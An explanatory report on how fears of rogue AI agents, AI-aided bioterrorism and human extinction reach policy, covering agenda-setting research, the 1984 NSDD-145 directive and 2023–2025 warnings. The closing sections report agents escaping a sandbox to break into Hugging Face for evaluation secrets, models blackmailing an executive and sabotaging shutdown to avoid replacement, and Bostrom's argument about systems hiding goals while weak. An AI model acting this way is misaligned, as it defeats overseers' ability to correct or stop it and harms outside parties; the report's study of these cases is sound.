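# Fear of rogue AI agents, AI-assisted bioterrorism and human extinction, and its effect on policy

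## What are the three fears, and how does a fear become a policy issue?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern three possible disasters. AI agents might escape the control of the people who run them. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email, with little human intervention.) AI might help someone build a biological weapon. And advanced AI might cause human extinction. Researchers, executives and campaigners have warned of all three for years, and by September 2026 the president of the United States was publicly responding to their warnings.

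People who argue about these warnings often conflate whether a fear is well founded with whether voicing it changes what governments do. The two questions need separate evidence, because governments can fail to act on a sound warning for decades or pass a law within months in response to a weak one.

### Three fears and the evidence for them

The press calls an agent "rogue" when it acts outside what its operators authorised. The word doesn't imply intent or a lasting goal, so an agent that deletes the wrong files after a badly worded instruction would qualify. The larger worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and AI pioneer, describes the usual mechanism in a passage in The Straits Times' September 2026 explainer, *Are we losing control of AI?*: the system may need to stay switched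 on to reach the goal people gave it, so it resists attempts to switch it off.

Investigators can look for direct evidence that agents exceed their authorisation in logs, incident reports and tests. One example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Judging whether anyone could have stopped them requires different facts, namely when the operators noticed, what they tried, and whether it worked.

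The bioterrorism fear is that a person will use AI to help carry out an attack. The important measure is uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. Researchers can estimate uplift by randomly assigning people to use either AI or ordinary internet access, then comparing how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in task. A real attack by someone with a long chatbot history would prove less than it seems to, since the attacker might have managed without the chatbot. The absence of attacks also proves little, because such attacks are rare with or without AI.

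Extinction is an outcome with no particular actor, and rogue systems, an engineered pathogen or a war could all lead to it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is wider and also covers permanent disempowerment or collapse. Nobody could observe human extinction and then use what they learned, so the case for the fear has to rest on reasoning about future systems, expert judgement, and smaller events that might be precursors.

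People in the AI industry often quote their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call "P(doom)". The Straits Times collected several of these figures. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25 per cent possibility that things go "really, really badly". These estimates are hard to compare, because Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's includes bad outcomes that people might survive. There are also no past cases to check them against, so each figure expresses little more than the strength of the speaker's belief.

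The Straits Times instead divides the dangers by how they arise. People could use AI to do something catastrophic, AI could cause harm while pursuing a goal that a human assigned, or AI could develop an objective that conflicts with human ones. The last two both belong to the fear of rogue agents, while the first includes cyberattacks and disinformation as well as weapons. Extinction is not a separate category, since any of the three might lead to it.

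### How speakers join the fears

Because the fears overlap, a speaker can move from one to another within a sentence. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as a major reason to slow AI development. He warned that a swarm of more capable agents, similarly misaligned with human priorities, could cause catastrophic damage. He has also said that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months if capabilities keep accelerating without sufficient guardrails.

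The actual incident was narrower than that. According to OpenAI, the agents were after secret information that they could use in the evaluation they were taking. Amodei's forecast requires assuming that capabilities keep rising, that the same misbehaviour survives in later systems, and that defenders fail to keep up. Extinction requires a further premise, that there is some path from controlling computers to killing everyone. The break-in is evidence of misbehaviour and weak safeguards, but it has almost no bearing on whether such a path exists.

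Sometimes the fears merge because events happen close together, without anyone arguing that they are connected. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think the technology might kill everyone before 2030. The Straits Times named his warning and the July break-in as the two causes of a single "AI panic". A reader could easily conclude that the break-in had shown the warning to be true.

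The fear a speaker emphasises affects which remedy seems natural. Better isolation of test systems addresses the fear of rogue agents, and tighter control of laboratory supplies addresses the fear of bioterrorism, but neither would satisfy someone who expects extinction. Researchers call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its causes, stakes and remedies stand out over others. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms AI already causes. It concludes that each narrative narrows the range of policies that seem possible, leading the extinction camp towards centralised control, accelerationists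 towards no regulation, and some critics of present harms towards a belief that reform is futile.

That is plausible, but three texts can show only how the stories differ, not that any official dropped an option after hearing one. Oldenburg and Papyshev write of a "potential" to enter policy-making, which is about as much as their method can support.

### Theories of attention and of risk

Political scientists and psychologists have studied how worries spread for more than fifty years, mostly on subjects other than AI. For the founding study of agenda setting, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were talking about, and coded the political coverage in the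 nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between how much emphasis major news items gave an issue and how high voters ranked it was +.967. They claimed, quoting the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". This claim is about salience, or how high an issue ranks among everything a person or institution attends to. An issue can worry people a great deal when a pollster asks about it and still have low salience.

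McCombs and Shaw said that their correlations did not prove the effect. They had compared one town's voters as a group with the media as a group, over a handful of issues, and much of the coverage reflected what the candidates were saying anyway. Later experiments provided firmer evidence. In *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed volunteers edited television newscasts and found that viewers then ranked the problems they had inserted as more important. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish on chosen subjects at randomly assigned times, and discussion of those subjects on Twitter increased.

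Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that what followed depended in large part on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) similarly describes a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide and make action possible. Advocates usually have a proposal before the problem becomes widely known, and wait for a chance to promote it.

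Public attention to a problem also tends to fade, a pattern Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972). At first, experts know of the problem but the public ignores it. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, but loses interest after realising what a solution would cost. After that, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Institutions founded during the period of enthusiasm often survive after it ends.

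In "Perception of Risk" (1987), Paul Slovic reported that lay people's judgements of hazards depend heavily on dread, a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it, whereas experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In "Probability Neglect" (2002), Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people react to the outcome and barely to its likelihood. In one experiment he cited, people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. If the same holds for AI, the difference between a 2 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of extinction may matter much less to the public than to the people who debate the estimates.

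In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term "securitisation" for what happens when a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued and so claims a right to emergency measures. The claim succeeds only if the audience accepts it. A warning of human extinction fits this description almost by definition, whether or not it is true.

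### Five links from warning to policy

These theories explain different parts of the process by which a fear becomes a policy issue. Splitting that process into five steps is useful because advocates and critics both tend to show success at one step and assume the rest.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: people meet the warning | Audience figures, view counts, records of briefings | Whether they believed it |
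| Belief: they accept it | Surveys with a comparison group that did not see the warning | Whether it outranks their other concerns |
| Salience: it ranks high among their concerns | Open questions about the most important problem; shares of news coverage or official time | Whether officials take it up |
| Official agenda: government works on it | Hearings, bills, working groups, drafts | Whether anything passes |
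| Binding decision: government commits itself | A signed directive, law or rule, with papers that trace it to the warning | Whether it lasts and whether anyone enforces it |

Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views by 14 September 2026. That is strong evidence that the posts were widely seen, although one person can account for many views. It is not evidence that viewers believed them. A person may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still name the cost of living when asked what government should fix. At a later stage, a bill puts an issue on the official agenda, but most bills never become law.

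A law is also weak evidence that the earlier steps in the chain happened. A law that follows a warning may have other causes, and officials can make binding decisions about problems most voters have never heard of.

Causal evidence is weaker for the later stages. Researchers can study exposure, belief and salience by randomly assigning thousands of people to groups, as they have done with warnings about AI. They can't randomly expose governments to a scare, and there are few governments to compare. Evidence about the official agenda and the binding decision therefore comes mostly from timing, archives and participants' memories. Comparisons across many events, like Birkland's, help somewhat. Much of the rest is anecdote, which can be very persuasive even when it is weak evidence of cause.

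### WarGames and the directive of 1984

On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, according to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, in a meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan retold the plot to cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computers.

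The account is specific about exposure and belief, giving dates, a setting and an expert's confirmation. It shows salience for only one man, who interrupted a meeting on nuclear weapons to talk about a film. The same events could have happened even if the public did not care.

The link to the official agenda is harder to judge. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the memos, working groups and studies that ended in the directive. A CIA official's routing note of 7 September 1983 provides a partial check. It accompanied an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official explained that Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on telecommunications protection. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve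 weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking and eavesdropping service. The official warned that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial. The note does not mention the film.

The timing fits Kaplan's account, and so does the new element, computers, which were the film's subject. But there were other reasons for a rewrite. Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a work from the NSA's own history programme, traces the directive to a struggle between agencies that had begun under Carter, when the NSA's director stalled a decision in the hope of better terms from the next administration. Among the pressures on the Reagan White House, Johnson lists Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow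 embassy and concern about the penetration of computers, but not the film. He also wrongly includes the exposure of the Walker spy ring, since by his own dating John Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

Congress was looking at the subject too. Its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), testified in October 1983 that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to a summary of the GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). In April 1984, a House subcommittee produced a report on computer security that GAO witnesses later cited.

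The film was partly a product of expert warning. Its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had described the dangers of networked computers in a 1967 paper, and he assured them that an outsider could dial into the air-defence computer. Ware's concern reached the president through the film at a time when the NSA had a proposal to offer and the White House was inclined to give the Pentagon the job. This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's window. It seems likely that the film drew the president's attention to the problem and perhaps affected the timetable, while the policy's content came from people who had wanted such a policy for years. A memo from the summer of 1983 that tied Reagan's question to deGraffenreid's group would make the case much stronger. Without one, the causal claim rests on Kaplan's reconstruction, and retellings have stated it with more certainty.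 The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* says the hacking plot "ended up changing the course of U.S. national security events".

The binding decision is not in dispute, because its text is public. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the field. It also made the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence chair of the main committee. Donald Latham held that post. According to Kaplan, he had supplied Vessey's alarming answer and then drafted the directive. Latham thus gained authority from the response to a danger he had confirmed, though this does not mean he was wrong about the danger.

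The directive binds federal departments but offers companies only encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, help. Kaplan describes it more broadly, as putting the NSA in charge of every computer network in the United States. An undated White House draft had aimed to secure "the Nation's capabilities", which the signed version changed to "the government's capabilities".

Even so, Congress objected. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition to an intelligence agency's role in civilian computing, and in 1987 Congress gave the Department of Commerce control of computer security except where classified government contracts were involved. Auditors had pointed out in the GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the dispute was largely over who should be in charge. Correspondence from the National Security Council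 (1992) confirms that the president signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990. By then the subject had dropped out of high-level politics. Kaplan writes that when real intrusions brought it back under President Clinton, senior officials were shocked by what seemed to them a new threat and did not remember NSDD-145, if they had ever known of it.

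## How did human extinction from AI become a subject for governments?

For most of its history, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity circulated mainly among mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. In the spring of 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies started issuing the warning themselves, with largely the same argument. By the autumn, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had quoted their warning in speeches.

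### The idea before 2023

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was mostly hopeful, and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

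Oldenburg and Papyshev trace today's extinction warnings to Good through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea that machines would inevitably surpass people. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to hasten the arrival of such machines. He later came to think that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. For years his main audience was readers of LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009.

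Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry its standard academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not make it kinder. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, since it can achieve little if someone switches it off. Such a system might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, in which case early tests would reveal nothing wrong. The weakness of the argument was that it concerned an idealised pursuer of goals, and in 2014 nobody had built anything much like one.

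By then, people worried about human extinction had begun to found organisations. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation, in 2014. The concern had already reached some powerful people, including Rees, who sat in the House of Lords, and Elon Musk, who was recommending Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers.

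Governments at first put aside the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In 2016 the Obama White House asked the public for views on AI, and MIRI was among those who replied. That October a White House committee published a report, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts. The committee described a future in which humans were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and noted that some industry leaders feared it. But it concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), it thought machines with general intelligence were decades away. Governments had therefore already heard the argument when they took up extinction seven years later. By then the technology seemed nearer, and different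 people were vouching for the danger.

### The Pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The organisers explained in their *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that they did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

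The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories asked whether people should automate all jobs, let machines flood information channels with propaganda, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. They wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Some of these proposals got further than the pause did. President Biden's executive order seven months later provided for watermarking guidance and the sharing of safety test results, although many other groups had been asking for similar measures.

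Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in its first report on 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The early list was unreliable because pranksters had added false names, such as Xi Jinping's. The total later passed 30,000. No major laboratory paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company in March.

The letter also started a quarrel among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The first work in its notes was a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Those researchers replied within days that the letter's organisers were worrying about imaginary digital minds while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) use this exchange to describe two stereotyped camps, "Ethics"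 and "Alignment". They suggest that the camps disagree mainly about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI nobody can control. The Alignment camp expects this eventually if development continues, while the Ethics camp thinks it very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

That difference accounts for much of the hostility. People who expect uncontrollable AI see working only on bias as futile, while people who don't expect it see talk of extinction as a way to take money and attention from those whom AI is already hurting. Yet Bristow and colleagues also find that both camps distrust AI companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same regulations. Many people fit neither stereotype, since their views on extinction don't determine, for example, how dangerous they think it is to release a model's code and weights to everyone.

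Oldenburg and Papyshev also consider the people who want AI to advance faster. This group's three manifestos differ on what should be governed and who should govern it.

| Group of speakers | Text compared | What they want governed | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who warn of extinction | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The development of superintelligence, with a global "off switch" | Governments acting together |
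| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen | As little as possible, since they see regulation as the threat | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| Critics of present harms | Distributed AI Research Institute | How people research, build and use AI, including a right to refuse harmful systems | The communities affected |

These texts represent the clearer positions in the debate. The Pause letter fits none of the rows well, because its organisers wrote about lost jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control, and cited both Bostrom and Gebru. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other channel. The events of the following months provide some evidence on that.

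### Hinton, Downing Street and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had helped to develop the neural networks that modern AI depends on, and said he wanted to speak about its dangers without considering the effect on his employer. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Critics could not dismiss Hinton, as they could Yudkowsky, as an outsider who had never built a leading system.

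Some politicians were still unsure how to interpret the idea. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

The British government was quicker. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*, this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat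 from AI. He had already committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing the chance of AI causing extinction should be "a global priority", as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and well over a hundred other professors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

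The one-sentence statement was easier to sign than the Pause letter because it contained no specific demands, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training models. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence so that more people could agree on it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement made this easier, and because so many respected people had signed it, politicians could quote it without having to defend Bostrom's reasoning.

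News reports concentrated on the executives, though they were a small minority of the signatories. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, Vincent wrote for Australia's ABC that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". The executives' involvement made others suspicious. The Atlantic published an essay titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", and Gebru objected that some of those warning of the danger had put billions of dollars into the companies concerned. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that societies could deal with several risks at once and that bias and misinformation were urgent too.

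The statement cannot have put the subject on the British government's agenda, because the meeting at Downing Street and the £100 million both came before it. Direct access to the three executives probably mattered more. But the statement brought the word "extinction" to many more officials. Sunak shared it on Twitter and said the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the world must take such warnings seriously. In September, as ANSA (2023) reported, Ursula von der Leyen cited the statement in her annual speech as president of the European Commission and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel.

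### Bletchley

Sunak had announced in June that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he warned about chemical and biological weapons, then cyberattacks and fraud, and then losing control of AI completely, which he put among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the extinction statement in full (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted to act anyway because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

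This is better evidence of influence than most stories about how a warning reached a politician, because Sunak named the warning and gave his reason. It does not show that he would have done nothing without it, since he also wanted Britain to become a centre for AI investment and told his audience that leading on safety would bring jobs. The warning also did not persuade him to legislate. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme, and proposed an international panel of experts. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* for The Spectator, conveyed little of Sunak's caution and thought "Dr Doom" a fitting nickname at certain points in the speech.

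At least in Britain, the warnings reached policy partly through several signatories who took official roles. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the Pause letter, was already chairing Sunak's taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Bengio, who had signed both letters, agreed to lead the international scientific report that came out of the summit.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a common text. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the uses of AI in housing, jobs, health and justice, and calls for work on fairness, bias and privacy. It then describes two sources of danger from the most capable general-purpose models, deliberate misuse and "unintended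 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the declaration's strongest phrase, they warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the declaration. They were always unlikely to appear in a text that the United States, China and the European Union could all accept. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) nevertheless reported that the countries had agreed AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", although the governments had not described the risk as one to humanity as a whole. The governments resolved only to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again, and they set no limits on developers, deadlines or means of enforcement.

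On the second day a smaller group discussed testing models for safety. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Meta, whose leaders had not signed the May statement. China was not listed. The summit therefore produced a broad agreement on vague language and a narrower one, among allies and companies, on the importance of working together.

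Governments had gone from saying in 2016 that loss of control should barely affect policy to discussing it at their own summit. But speeches and declarations are poor evidence of how much the subject mattered to them relative to other problems. A count of how often legislators raised each problem over the same months would be a much better measure.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Two days before the summit, Biden signed his executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The villain is a sentient, rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden was not already worried about AI, the film gave him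 "plenty more to worry about".

The story clearly resembles the one about Reagan and *WarGames*, even in its location. Two days later Fortune (2023) went further than Reed had, writing that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried, and the rest of the Associated Press story supports this. Biden's cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and his science advisers had focused on it at two of theirs. He had pressed executives and civil society groups about it, including at a meeting in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in American cinemas in July. AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House by late July.

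The order's contents point the same way. Boak and O'Brien trace its provisions on labelling AI-generated content to Biden's alarm at fake images, including some of himself and his dog, and at software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried that swindlers would telephone older people in a relative's voice. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed for attention to harms of that kind, and the order also covered privacy, civil rights and workers. All of this can be explained without the film. It might have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but there is no sign that it changed the order's provisions or timing. The case for its influence is much weaker than the one for *WarGames*, since Reagan questioned his top general after seeing that film.

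### P(doom)

While governments were settling on words like "catastrophic", journalists were asking people to estimate the probability of disaster from AI. This estimate is called "P(doom)", a half-joking use of probability notation. The programmer Tim Tyler may have been the first to use the term, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. For over a decade it was shorthand among people who knew roughly what the others meant by "doom". After GPT-4 came out, reporters and podcast hosts started asking executives and even regulators for theirs. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said about 15 per cent. In December 2023 Kevin Roose of The New York Times described P(doom) as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

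The answers range from less than 0.01 per cent, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to more than 99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They cover different outcomes and periods, and people arrived at them in different ways. Hinton's own impression is above 50 per cent, but he lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent to allow for the views of others. Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent, from July 2023, started from an even chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI itself, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. His estimate includes deliberate attacks by humans, which many people would not count as AI causing doom.

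In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14.4 per cent. When they asked other respondents for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause it, so stable beliefs should have produced a lower figure. The respondents were probably not reporting stable beliefs, so their answers are better evidence that many researchers think the risk is real than of how large it is.

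Reporters, though, found the numbers convenient. They could print a 10 per cent estimate beside a 99 per cent one without explaining the reasons for either, and a number fits into a headline more easily than an argument about goals and resources. Axios put Amodei's 25 per cent estimate in a headline in September 2025. Such coverage tells readers something true and surprising, that people who build AI think it might end in disaster, but gives them no way to judge whether those people are right. Some critics regard a stated P(doom) mainly as a sign that the speaker belongs to the group that takes the question seriously.

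### The warnings of 2025

In January 2025 the US government, the most important audience for these warnings, came under new leadership. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and governments meeting in Paris in February were more interested in investment than in catastrophic risks. Those giving the warnings responded with more detailed stories and more specific demands.

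In April the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. By late 2027 the systems are far more capable than people and secretly pursuing goals of their own. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control. In the other, it races against China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Combining rogue agents, bioweapons and extinction in a single plot makes the scenario memorable, but it also requires many separate assumptions to hold. Kokotajlo's own median date for the arrival of such systems was 2028, a year later than the title suggests.

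Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI. AI 2027 presents the race with China as a warning, but Vance evidently took it as a reason to doubt that a pause would work.

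Yudkowsky returned in September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that because engineers grow modern AI through training rather than design it piece by piece, its drives will not be the ones anybody intended, and that a superintelligence with such drives would use up what humans need to live. They propose an international ban that would put any collection of more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 under monitoring, which goes far beyond the six months that the Pause letter requested. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed it. He said he was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to extinction, but he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

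On 22 September the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and several former heads of state or government, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. They warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but did not use the word "extinction". The organisers' suggested red lines included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Diplomats can negotiate specific prohibitions like these more easily than they can negotiate over the probability of extinction.

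A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, though the institute's own website dates it to September. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The site later showed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the Pause letter had. The signatories were an unusual mix, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement, whose proposed ban would have required their companies to stop some of their work.

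## What did AI agents do in 2026, and were they "rogue"?

### The staged tests of 2025

The warnings of 2025 were mostly about future systems, but campaigners could also point to laboratory tests in which existing models had behaved alarmingly. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which 16 models from several companies handled email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had removed nearly every less harmful way for the model to avoid being replaced, and they said they knew of no such case outside the laboratory. A month earlier Palisade Research, a non-profit, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's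 o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), compared such studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had read human traits into their animals, relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper argued that research on AI "scheming" had the same faults. A model that blackmails a fictional executive, in a story written to invite blackmail, may be doing little more than continuing the story. That explanation was harder to apply to the incidents of July 2026, because the agents broke into real companies' computers.

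### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct route to the internet.

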